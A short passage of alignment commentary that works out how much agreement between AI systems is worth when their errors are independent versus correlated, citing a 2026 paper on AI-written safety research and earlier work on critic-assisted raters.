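Finally, the author suggests trusting AI systems where different approaches converge. How much this is worth depends on how independent they are. Suppose that three systems are each right 70% of the time on a question with two possible answers, which are equally likely beforehand. If they err independently and all agree, the chance that they are right is

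0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93%

If they always make the same mistakes, their agreement leaves the chance at 70%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which discusses AI-written safety research, warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI outputs more alike than human ones. It adds that the mistakes left after training will tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. Saunders and colleagues had a similar worry about training models to satisfy raters who use a critic.
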